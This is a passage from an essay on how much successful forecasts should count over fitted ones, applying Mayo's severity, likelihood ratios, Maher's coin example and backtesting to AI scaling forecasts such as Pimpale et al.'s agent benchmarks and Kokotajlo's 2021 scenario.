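Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use overfitting to explain why successfully predicting new data seems more impressive than fitting known data. They suggest that fitting known data, or accommodation, is a poor method only when the person doing it fails to guard against overfitting.

Hitchcock and Sober give an example with two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from the first part of a data set and then predicts the rest very accurately. Annie has all the data from the start and builds her theory to fit them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober deny that there is one answer to whose theory will predict better in future.

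If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, it will do equally well for both. If they propose different theories and anyone can compute the two Akaike scores, Penny's success adds no further evidence, because the scores already account for overfitting. But if nobody else can see the theories or how Penny and Annie built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

A hypothetical example shows how strong that evidence can be. Suppose half of all forecasters are careful to guard against overfitting. Careful forecasters predict the later data accurately with probability 0.7, and careless ones with probability 0.1. Penny's success then raises the probability that she was careful from 0.5 to 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. Annie's theory would have fitted her data whether she was careful or not, so the probability that she was careful stays at 0.5.

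Annie also has an advantage because she used more data. If Penny fits a straight line to five yearly figures and Annie fits one to ten, the typical error in Penny's growth rate is about 2.9 times as large as in Annie's. So a reader who can check that Annie did not overfit should prefer her forecast. Penny's method mostly benefits people who cannot check this.

OpenAI did not release the small-model results behind its GPT-4 predictions, so outsiders could judge its curves only by whether they predicted correctly. When a forecaster publishes the data and code, readers can compute the score themselves, but they may still miscount k, the number of fitted parameters. A line that appears to have two parameters in effect has a third if the forecaster chose its start date by looking at the graph. Such choices are common and hard to see, so successful prediction remains useful evidence even when the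 equation is public.

### Cross-validation and backtests

A forecaster who doesn't want to wait for new data can hold back some of the old data. The usual method is cross-validation. With ten measurements, the forecaster fits the curve to nine, predicts the tenth and records the error. She does this ten times, leaving out a different measurement each time, and averages the errors. She can also leave out several at once. Each prediction is tested against a measurement that its fit did not use, although every measurement is used in other fits. Werndl notes that for large samples, leaving out one measurement at a time is equivalent to using Akaike's criterion.

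Cross-validation assumes that the measurements are independent and come from the same distribution. Measurements ordered in time rarely meet this assumption. Suppose a quantity doubled every year from 2018 to 2023, and the forecaster leaves out 2020. She can estimate the missing value almost exactly from the figures for 2019 and 2021. Her estimate would be just as accurate if growth had stopped in 2024, so her small error shows that she can fill gaps in the record but gives little evidence that she can predict later years. Neighbouring points may also share an error, for instance if one company overstated the size of several models in a row.

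A backtest keeps the data in chronological order. The forecaster picks a past date, fits the method only to earlier data, and compares the forecast with what followed. She then repeats this with later dates. Each fit has to extrapolate, as a real forecast does. But a backtest has fewer results to average than cross-validation does, and its early fits use very little data. It also covers only the past, so if growth never slowed during those years, the backtest cannot show how the method would perform in a slowdown.

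### How a backtest leaks

A backtest leaks when information from after the cut-off date gets into the forecast. The obvious example is a later measurement left in the fit by mistake. Leaks from the forecaster's own knowledge of later results are harder to prevent.

A forecaster in 2026 may want to know how well an exponential curve would have predicted the years after 2022. She fits one to the data up to 2022, and it predicts the later years very well. But she chose an exponential because she had already seen that the later data followed one. Someone forecasting in 2022 might have found that a straight line, an exponential and a curve that levelled off all fitted the data equally well. If that person gave the three equal weight, the chance of choosing correctly was one in three. The backtest measures how accurate the exponential was, but not the risk of choosing a different curve.

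The same thing can happen with the choice of measure, start date and rule for excluding unusual models. Scores probably rose steadily on a benchmark that forecasters still talk about in 2026, because people lose interest in tests that models solved at once or never solved. Revised data can also leak later information into the test. If an organisation corrected its estimate of a 2021 model's compute in 2024, someone forecasting in 2022 would have had the uncorrected figure.

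One remedy is to backtest the choice of curve as well as the curve itself. The forecaster lists the candidates, writes down a rule for choosing among them, and applies the rule at every cut-off date using only what was available then. She should also report the errors of the candidates the rule rejected. Neither step removes the leak entirely, because she drew up the list in 2026. Removing it entirely requires a forecast published before the data exist.

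### Searching for a result

Choosing the winning curve afterwards is one case of a problem that statisticians have argued about since at least the 1950s. Mayo retells an example from Leslie Kish. In the late 1940s, researchers tested ideas derived from Freud by comparing how parents had trained their infants with the children's later personalities. They found, for example, that high social standards were more common among children who had been weaned gradually than among those weaned abruptly.

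A result is statistically significant at the 0.05 level if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. The researchers had run 460 significance tests. Eighteen were significant at that level, and 11 of those were in the direction that the psychological theory predicted. If infant training had no effect on anything, chance would produce about 23 significant results on average (5% of 460). The study found fewer than that, yet someone who read only about the 11 successes would have thought the theory well supported.

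Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, gives the example of researchers who compare breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 factors and report only the most significant difference, at about the 0.05 level. If none of the differences is real and the tests are independent, the probability of finding at least one that significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

### Severity

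Mayo concludes that how well the data support a hypothesis depends on the procedure that produced the match between them. In her definition, a hypothesis H passes a severe test with data x if two conditions hold:

1. x fits H.
2. If H were false, the test would very probably have produced a worse fit.

The severity of the test is the probability in the second condition. In the breast-feeding example, the search had a 0.64 probability of finding an impressive difference by chance, so the severity is about 0.36. If the researchers had chosen that one factor in advance, the severity would have been 0.95.

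A likelihood ratio uses only the probabilities of the observed result under each hypothesis, so the ratio for the one reported factor, taken alone, is the same whether the researchers examined 1 factor or 20. Mayo sees this as the root of the disagreement. Bayesians and others who judge evidence by likelihoods alone say the search is irrelevant, while she says it must count because it changes the probability of error.

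The two sides disagree less than this suggests if the judge specifies the evidence carefully. Someone who sees all 20 results can use the 19 failures too. Someone who sees only the best of the 20 learns that at least one factor reached the 0.05 level, which would happen by chance with probability 0.64. No hypothesis can give that report a probability above 1, so the likelihood ratio against chance cannot exceed 1/0.64, or about 1.6. For a factor chosen in advance, the limit is 1/0.05, or 20. A Bayesian can therefore discount the best result as heavily as Mayo does, but only if the Bayesian knows about the search.

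### The charge of two definitions

Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo needs one definition of severity for searches and another for ordinary measurement. In their example, which Mayo quotes, Marsha measures her desk with a tape and concludes that it is 150 centimetres wide, give or take one. She is very reliable, so her measurement, like the average of the students' test scores, ought to count as a severe test even though she used it to construct the hypothesis.

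They offered two readings of Mayo's second condition. On the "rigid" reading, we ask how likely the procedure would be to fit this particular hypothesis so well if the hypothesis were false. If the desk is 200 centimetres wide, the tape will almost never read 150, so Marsha passes. But the researcher who searched through 20 factors also passes, because this reading treats her one reported factor as if she had chosen it in advance.

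On the "non-rigid" reading, we ask how likely the procedure was to produce a fit with whatever hypothesis it led to. The researcher now fails, as she should, because she was likely to find something that fitted. But Marsha also fails, because she would have announced a figure that matched her tape however wide the desk was. Neither reading gives the right result for both of them.

Mayo replies that both readings misstate her condition, which concerns the probability that the procedure would lead someone to infer a false hypothesis. Marsha always infers some width, but hardly ever a wrong one, so her test is severe. The researcher's test is not severe, because she would often infer an effect that does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Mayo uses two versions of the definition that reflect a single idea. In her 2008 paper, Mayo makes the stronger claim that the criterion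 "remains fixed" and only the way to apply it changes.

Mayo's reply answers the charge of inconsistency, since asking the same question gives the right answer for both Marsha and the researcher. But it makes severity depend on how the procedure is described, which can be hard to settle. To get 0.64, she assumes that none of the 20 effects is real, although the hypothesis under test concerns only one of them. It is also debatable whether the search should include factors that the researchers considered but never tested. Forecasters face the same question about curves they sketched and abandoned.

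Her distinction is still useful for forecasts. A forecaster who estimates a past doubling time from reliable figures is like Marsha, while one who tries 20 combinations of benchmark and start date and then publishes the straightest line is like the researcher who searched.

### Two tests of the same trend

Severity and likelihood ratios both show why some successful predictions are very weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster claims that a quantity doubles every six months, while a rival claims it has just slowed to one doubling a year. A single measurement is typically off by half a doubling. The band that should catch 95% of results if the forecaster's trend holds therefore extends almost one doubling each way, from about half the forecast value to about twice it.

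The two views differ by t/12 doublings t months after the forecast. At just under seven months, the gap is 0.56 of a doubling, and most results would fall inside the band even if growth had slowed. At just under 17 months, the gap is 1.4 doublings, and most results would fall outside the band if growth had slowed.

| | After almost 7 months | After almost 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a result in the band if the trend holds | 0.95 | 0.95 |
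| Probability of a result in the band if growth has slowed | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood ratio for the trend if the result is in the band | 1.19 | 4.75 |
| Likelihood ratio for the trend if the result is outside it | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Severity with which the trend passes | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A judge who starts with even odds should raise the probability of the trend to 0.54 after a success at seven months and to 0.83 after a success at 17. So even a truthful announcement at seven months that the latest model landed "right inside the predicted range" should hardly change anyone's mind. A miss at seven months would be more informative than a success, since it would shift the odds 4 to 1 against the trend.

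These figures assume that the forecaster knows the starting value and the doubling time exactly. In practice the band usually widens with distance, because a small error in the growth rate builds up over time. If the typical error at 17 months were a whole doubling instead of half of one, a 95% band would contain about 71% of results after a slowdown, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 4.75 to about 1.3. A distant prediction is a better test only if the gap between it and the rival's prediction grows faster than the band widens.

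Recording only whether a result fell inside the band also discards information. Suppose the result of the 17-month test falls just on the trend's side of the midpoint between the two forecasts. The forecaster counts it as a success because it is inside the band. But it was almost as probable under the slowdown as under the trend, so its likelihood ratio is barely above 1.

Severity and the likelihood ratio lead to different assessments of this result. If growth had slowed, the probability of a result at least this close to the trend would be about 0.08, so the trend passes Mayo's second condition with a severity of 0.92. Yet the result does not favor the trend over the slowdown, because a figure this far below the trend's forecast would be just as surprising if the trend held. Mayo could answer that the result supports a more modest claim. In her example of a significance test, a measurement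 well above some value supports only the claim that the true figure exceeds that value. Here, a result well above the slowdown's forecast is good evidence that growth was faster than one doubling a year, but poor evidence that the rate was one doubling every six months. The likelihood ratio is the better guide for choosing between two stated forecasts.

The forecaster must also decide in advance which result will count. Mayo describes a researcher who keeps collecting data until the results appear to rule out zero, which is certain to happen eventually even if the true value is zero. A forecaster can similarly wait for a model that falls in the band. Suppose three new models come out at about the 17-month mark, their errors are independent, and she announces success if any of them falls in the band. If growth has slowed, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, instead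 of 0.20 for a single model. If the trend holds, the probability is almost 1, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to about 2.

### Backtesting forecasts of AI agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six forecasting methods on past data, then published forecasts of AI agents' capabilities about a year ahead. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, to work through a task over many steps.

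Two of the methods use an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score directly from either a model's training compute or its release date. The other four first use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from compute or date, and then use an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure.

One intermediate measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Earlier research found that it accounts for about 80% of that variation.

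The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and finally fitted it to the three oldest and predicted the newest. They counted errors only for frontier models, those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) on a scale where a perfect score is 1, so 0.1 means ten percentage points.

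| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The method that forecast from compute through Elo did worst by a wide margin. This would have been hard to guess from the fit, because a straight line accounted for more than 91% of the variation in every pairing of compute or date with Elo or PC-1. Differences between the better methods are less certain because each group contained few frontier models.

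To guard against leaks, Pimpale and colleagues calculated PC-1 from only the scores available up to each cut-off, leaving out the benchmark they were trying to predict. They also reported the errors of all six methods. Leaks are harder to prevent with Elo ratings. The researchers point out that a rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool. A rating taken from today's leaderboard therefore partly reflects contests with models released later. A strict backtest would use the ratings as they stood at each cut-off.

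They then chose the route from release date through Elo for their forecasts, although it had come second in the backtest, because Elo ratings existed for almost every frontier model, while compute figures and full sets of benchmark scores did not. They made this choice after seeing the errors, so the method's backtest error of 0.095 is probably slightly lower than its error on new data would be. The bigger uncertainty is whether the figure applies to agents at all, because none of the six benchmarks in the backtest required a model to work through a long task with tools.

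### The forecasts for January 2026

Two of the forecasts were for January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) and Cybench (cybersecurity challenges). An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues built, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. They therefore made a low forecast for simple scaffolds and a high one for the best available.

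| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |

The paper's introduction gives 55% and 85% for SWE-bench instead. The difference is small, but anyone scoring the forecast has to decide which figures to use. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method left out the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

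These forecasts came out in February 2025, so later results could not have influenced them. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, one of the highest scores any developer had published by the target date. That is about six points below the forecast of 87%, well within the typical error in the backtest.

How strongly this result supports the method depends on which rival forecast it is compared with. Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 9.5 points, as in the backtest. The result then favors the method by nearly 6 to 1 over a forecast that the best score would stay at 62.2%. Against a forecast of slower progress to 75%, the likelihood ratio is about 1, because the result fell almost halfway between the two forecasts. The result is good evidence that agents improved a great deal in 2025, but it does not distinguish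 the forecast trend from a somewhat slower one.

The benchmark was also unreliable. Pimpale and colleagues had chosen SWE-bench Verified partly because people had checked every problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, all ones that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved all 500 problems would score about 84%, which is below the forecast. The forecasting method assumed that scores could rise to 100%, so some of the six-point shortfall may come from the benchmark rather than slower progress. But the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would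 raise scores. The published score alone is not enough to tell which effect was larger.

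## Weighing the forecaster's record and the number of forecasts made

Few readers of a scaling forecast can check its code or reconstruct the judgments behind it, so many look instead at whether its author has been right before. Penny's success was this kind of indirect evidence, because it suggested that she had not overfitted. Several philosophers have argued that we can learn much more than that about a forecaster from a good record.

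### Maher's coin tosses

In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) imagined someone who watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, reads the results back and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. A second person writes down all 100 results before any toss, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both have made the same claim, and the same 99 results agree with it. But the people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the 100th toss at about 1/2 in the first case and close to 1 in the second. Hardly anyone could guess 99 tosses by luck, so the second person probably has some way of predicting them.

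Let H be the full list of 100 results and E the first 99. M_H states that the person's method produced H, and O states that the method had E as an input. Maher's claim is

P(H | M_H, E, not-O) > P(H | M_H, E, O)

To keep the proof simple, he assumed that a method is either completely reliable or no better than chance. (He later extended the result to degrees of reliability.) If r is the judge's probability that the method is reliable, and δ is the probability of H given E if the method is random, then H has a probability of

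r + (1 − r) × δ

For the coin, δ is 1/2. Predicting the tosses raises r, which raises the probability of H, but reading back the results afterward does not change r, because someone who cannot foresee tosses can do that too.

The inequality depends on several assumptions. One is that the judge is unsure whether the method is reliable. If she is certain that nobody can foresee coin tosses, r stays at zero and the predictor's success makes no difference. Another is that whether someone makes a prediction is not itself evidence about the outcome. Maher describes an experimenter who secretly tosses the coin beforehand and asks for predictions only if the 100th toss was tails, so being asked to predict is evidence against heads on that toss.

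### Ten correct forecasts

AI forecasters never have 99 clean successes, so a shorter record is more realistic. Suppose a judge gives a forecaster a 1% chance of having a completely reliable method. The forecaster then gets ten forecasts right, each of which a guesser would have had an even chance of getting right. A guesser would get all ten with probability 1/1,024, so the probability that the method is reliable becomes

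0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.91

The forecaster's next even-chance forecast then has a probability of about 0.96. But this number depends heavily on what the ten forecasts were like. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Probability that the method is reliable |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.91 |
| A reliable method is right 80% of the time | 0.53 |
| A guesser had a 90% chance of getting each forecast right | 0.03 |
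| All ten forecasts depended on the same even-chance event | 0.02 |

The last two rows describe many AI forecasts. "Models will improve at coding" was an easy forecast in most recent years. Ten forecasts about ten benchmarks may all depend mainly on whether companies keep building larger models, in which case they count for little more than one forecast.

### What a correct prediction can reveal

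In Marc Lange's 2001 version of Maher's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both people expect the pattern to continue. Their forecasts for the 100th toss now seem about equally good. Lange concluded that the difference in Maher's version comes from whether we think the list is an "arbitrary conjunction", a set of claims in which learning that one is true gives no reason to believe the others. An example is "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number". A random-looking list of tosses also looks like one, until someone correctly predicts 99 of them and we suspect that something connects them.

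Maher's formula can handle the alternating tosses, because the judge can see for herself that continuing the pattern is a good method. Lange's example still shows that an author's record is most useful when the judge can't see such a pattern. Anyone can see a steady exponential trend on a graph, so it matters less who noticed it first, provided nobody searched through many graphs to find it. A scenario with thirty claims about chips, chatbots and elections is more like the random-looking list. If its author is right about chips, that supports the claims about elections mainly by suggesting that the author has good judgment.

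Peter Lipton thought that prediction protects against fudging, or forcing a theory to fit awkward data, because only a scientist who already knows the data can do this. For example, chemists once believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, supporters of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Lipton argued that scientists are poor judges of their own fudges. A forecaster who adds a one-off "pause" to her curve to explain two disappointing years may sincerely think that it belongs there. Knowing that a theory was made to fit existing data is therefore a useful warning. Readers wouldn't need it if they could recognize every forced step, since they could then simply think less of the theory for those steps.

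Roger White compared a theorist to an archer. If a theorist chooses a theory that fits the data, either she designed it to fit or her way of choosing theories is reliably aimed at the truth. The match is therefore evidence of good aim unless we know that she designed the theory to fit. White also claimed that prediction would keep some of its advantage even for a reader who knew everything the scientific community knew, because scientists cannot be sure how reliable their own instruments and standards of evidence are. This is plausible for AI forecasting, where people disagree about whether to trust straight lines on logarithmic graphs. A long run of successful forecasts would be evidence about that standard as well as about the people who use it.

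Eric Barnes thinks we should ask on what basis people endorse theories, rather than how they build them. In his sense, people endorse a theory when they publicly give it a probability high enough that their credibility depends on the outcome. That probability must also be at least as high as the one the person judging the theory would give. A result is novel for an endorser who did not base the stated probability on having observed it. Suppose a forecaster borrows somebody else's exponential curve and publicly gives it a 90% chance of holding for three more years. She didn't build the curve, but she gains credibility if it holds and loses credibility if it doesn't. Endorsement also comes in degrees, since someone who says 90% risks more credibility than someone who says 55%. In Barnes's view, success confirms the background beliefs that led the endorser to make the prediction. For a compute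 forecast, one such belief might be that companies can keep raising money for larger data centers.

### The case against crediting predictions

Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" because he held that a forecaster's grounds matter and the timing does not. Maher's formula gives the same result when we know the forecaster was guessing, because r is then zero. Keynes's argument does not settle the case where we cannot tell whether the forecaster was guessing. In that case, a run of correct predictions is evidence that the forecaster had good grounds, even if we never learn what they were. A reader who can examine the grounds should rely mostly on them.

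Accommodation may even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén, in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that a scientist who has already made a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it. Someone who builds the hypothesis afterward can fit it to the data, so they have no need to distort them. The distortion may be unintentional. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by looking for slightly brighter sparks. More than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect, although N-rays do not exist.

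Dellsén uses a rule of Richard Jeffrey's for uncertain data. The new probability of hypothesis H is its probability if the data D are accurate and its probability if they are not, each weighted by how likely that is:

P(H | D) × P(D) + P(H | not-D) × P(not-D)

Suppose a forecast has a probability of 0.8 if the reported data are accurate and 0.3 if they are not. Suppose also that the judge is 98% sure that accommodated data are accurate but only 90% sure that predicted data are. The forecast's probability is then 0.79 if the data were accommodated and 0.75 if they were predicted. The difference is small here, and Dellsén accepts that prediction may have other advantages that outweigh it. His argument matters most when forecasters produce or grade the results themselves, as when a company predicts the score of its own model, and matters little when an independent organization measures the outcome.

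Syrjänen argued in 2023 that bad research practices can spoil evidence gathered after a theory as well as before it. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, quote his conclusion that prediction and accommodation "appear roughly on a par", or that accommodation is even superior in the context he considers. They agree that one must examine how the theory and the evidence are connected in each case. Forecasters have similar bad practices, such as reinterpreting a vague claim once the result is in or mentioning only the forecasts that came true.

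Mortera and Thompson's example, adapted from a California murder case, shows why a forecaster's prior knowledge matters. The defendant says that he only witnessed the killing and that the killer was Samoan. Pacific Islanders make up about 1% of the city's population. A DNA report on blood from an unknown person at the scene finds a profile much more common among Samoans than in most other populations. In their model, a guilty defendant who knew about the report would certainly blame a Samoan, and one who didn't would do so with probability 0.05. If the killer was Samoan, the defendant would say so either way. His statement therefore favors a Samoan killer over his own guilt by 20 to 1 if he hadn't heard about the report, and not at all if he had.

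### Mendeleev's missing elements

Philosophers have argued over these views using the history of the periodic table. By the mid-nineteenth century, chemists knew of more than 60 elements. Dmitri Mendeleev noticed that when he arranged them by atomic weight, similar properties recurred at intervals. In 1871 he claimed that gaps in the pattern belonged to undiscovered elements, and he described three of them in detail. Five years earlier, when John Newlands presented his own arrangement, someone had asked him whether he had tried alphabetical order. Other chemists were skeptical of Mendeleev's claim too, since earlier searches for patterns had achieved little.

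Then Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, and four years later Lars Nilson discovered scandium. Both elements matched descriptions Mendeleev had given. Confidence in his remaining prediction rose so much that the Royal Society gave him its Davy Medal in 1882, four years before Clemens Winkler found the third element, germanium. Maher argues that the amount of data cannot explain this change, because the prediction of germanium rested on 62 elements in 1871 and on only 64 after scandium was discovered. Maher thinks the two successful predictions impressed chemists and led them to take the search for patterns seriously.

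The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute that followed. The historian Stephen Brush found that timing made no difference in several other episodes, including the revival of the big bang theory, but concluded that it did help Mendeleev. Eric Scerri and John Worrall examined the episode in detail in 2001 and disputed Brush's conclusion about Mendeleev. They thought the history supported Worrall's view that the date of a discovery has no importance in itself. Barnes argued that the elements Mendeleev had predicted, unlike those he had accommodated, could confirm his method and background beliefs in the eyes of other chemists.

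Maher's count of 62 and 64 elements does not show which of these views is right. Mendeleev used the known elements to arrange his table, but he could not have used measurements of gallium, so Worrall would also expect gallium to count for more than another known element. Maher and Worrall are closer than the dispute suggests, because Maher's proof depends on whether the method had the evidence as an input, not on the date of the evidence. But Worrall takes the success to support the periodic law directly, while Maher takes it to support Mendeleev's method first and, through the method, the law.

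### Counting the forecasters

The figure of 0.91 assumed that the judge chose whom to watch before the results came in. In practice, most people hear of a forecaster because some striking forecast came true. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten even-chance forecasts, and all of them are guessing. The probability that at least one of them gets all ten right is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.62

So even if nobody had a working method, there would be a 0.62 chance that somebody forecast the result correctly. A report that somebody did is therefore weak evidence, like the best of the 20 comparisons between breast-fed and bottle-fed children. It can favor the claim that some method works by at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6 to 1.

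A perfect record can still be evidence of a reliable method even if it was found by searching through many forecasters. If each of the 1,000 people has an independent 1% chance of having a reliable method, we should expect the perfect records to belong to about ten reliable forecasters and one lucky guesser. A randomly chosen winner would then have about a 91% chance of being reliable. But if a judge checks all 1,000 records and finds only one winner instead of the expected 11, she should doubt the 1% figure, because a single winner is about 2,000 times as probable if everybody was guessing as it is if that figure is right.

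A judge therefore needs to know about the forecasters who were wrong, who get much less attention. *2025 in AI predictions* is useful because it collects forecasts from many people and marks the failures. For example, one person expected an AI system to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the collection gives the high score as 37.2%. When nobody has counted the failures, the best check is to ask the successful forecaster for more forecasts, since someone who got ten right by luck has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next ten right.

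### Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story of how AI might develop up to 2026. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written to launch his later scenario, praises the story highly but lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

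A more systematic assessment, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The assessment prints totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

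The evaluator was especially impressed by the forecast that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The evaluator first compared this with a run of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fourteenth of the forecast, but a reader pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3 × 10²⁵. One of the worst misses was the forecast that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Eli Lifland, who later worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027, influenced several grades, though he did not check or endorse them all.

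A score of 19 out of 35 is more impressive the fewer of these claims another well-informed person would have got right in 2021. Suppose for simplicity that the claims are independent and that a forecaster with unusual skill gets 55% of them fully right. If an ordinary expert would have got 25% right, the record favors unusual skill over ordinary expertise by about 900 to 1. If an ordinary expert would have got 50% right, the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1. The evaluator compares the forecaster only with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who had a lower average score, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

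In a 2025 exchange, Thane asked Kokotajlo whether he had made unusually good predictions or had simply paid attention to the right things before others did. Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him the story seemed "about right". He added that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right things when nobody else does and extrapolate in fairly basic ways. If so, his record is better evidence for this method than for any special talent, since others who followed the field closely seem to have expected much the same. The method may also give less of an advantage now that many more people are watching AI.

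Barnes's account gives another reason for caution. Kokotajlo presented the story as one way things might go and did not attach a probability to each claim, so he risked less credibility than someone who gave each claim an 80% probability. But he could not choose afterward which claims to publish, and anyone can count the misses.

The annual State of AI Report also makes public forecasts and grades them itself. It counted 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Its 48% hit rate is close to Kokotajlo's 54%, but the report usually forecasts only one year ahead and covers different questions, so comparing the two rates does not show who is the better forecaster.

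We can learn little from Kokotajlo's record about the theory behind his later work. The evaluator thought his technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society, and the share of his claims that were fully right fell with each year. Kokotajlo told Thane that AI 2027 attempts something harder, because it describes about two years of ordinary progress followed by an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. The 2021 story forecast ordinary growth well, which is a reason to take the early part of AI 2027 seriously, but it is not evidence for the accelerating curve in AI 2027's timelines model.

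### Ngo's question to Yudkowsky

Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed a much thinner record in a written conversation. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, whether OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was evidence against his views and for those of another researcher, Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for the viewpoint of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction about it". He thought Christiano's viewpoint was close to Amodei's. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky could think of none in particular, and said that on his model of the future he should not expect to know such things, except in "a rare flash of predictability".

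The conversation doesn't include the date, wording or probability of Amodei's prediction, or what he had already seen when he made it, so a judge can learn little about him from it. Ngo remembered that Christiano was optimistic about language models in the summer of 2018, but did not know how far OpenAI's internal work on GPT-2 had advanced by then. Amodei also worked at OpenAI, so the same question arises about him. Even if he had seen nothing relevant, one success does not establish that his method was reliable. If a guesser had a one in ten chance of making the same prediction, a judge who had given Amodei's method a 1% probability of being reliable should raise that to only about 9%.

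The prediction is more useful for judging the theory that larger models trained on more data gain new abilities. GPT-3 supports this theory regardless of who predicted it, as long as the theory made such a model more probable than rival theories did. If the theory gave it a probability of 0.5 and Yudkowsky's view gave it 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 5 in favor of the theory. But people can easily decide after the event that their theory implied it all along. A supporter's advance prediction is evidence that the 0.5 was not made up in hindsight.

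Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 was enough to show that a similar model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3, would match human performance. His doubt was reasonable, because a theory can be right that scale brings new abilities and still be wrong about how strong those abilities will become.

His own lack of predictions does not count as a failed prediction, because a theory about what happens when AI reaches general intelligence may imply little about the years before. But those years then give the theory little support either, so anyone who finds it convincing has to rely on its arguments instead of its record.

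Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky came closer to a testable claim. He doubted that AI systems without much general intelligence would become better at scientific research than people of very low ability, and Ngo called this a strong prediction. But it would be hard to score, because if a system did good research, people could still disagree about how much general intelligence it had. Yudkowsky also thought that many published papers contribute little to science, so he would not have counted a well-reviewed paper by an AI system as a refutation. Ngo said this made it harder to find tests whose results they would predict differently.

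## A compute-trend forecast published after its data, judged step by step

Unlike Yudkowsky's claim about scientific research, the growth rate in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) is easy to score. OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It fitted this rate to runs that were already public, so the rate's agreement with those runs was pure accommodation at the time of publication. Later runs have shown which parts of the forecast deserved belief.

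### The runs and the claim

OpenAI's chart has 15 systems. One of the earliest is AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the boom in deep learning. The latest are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing systems that DeepMind described in late 2017. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

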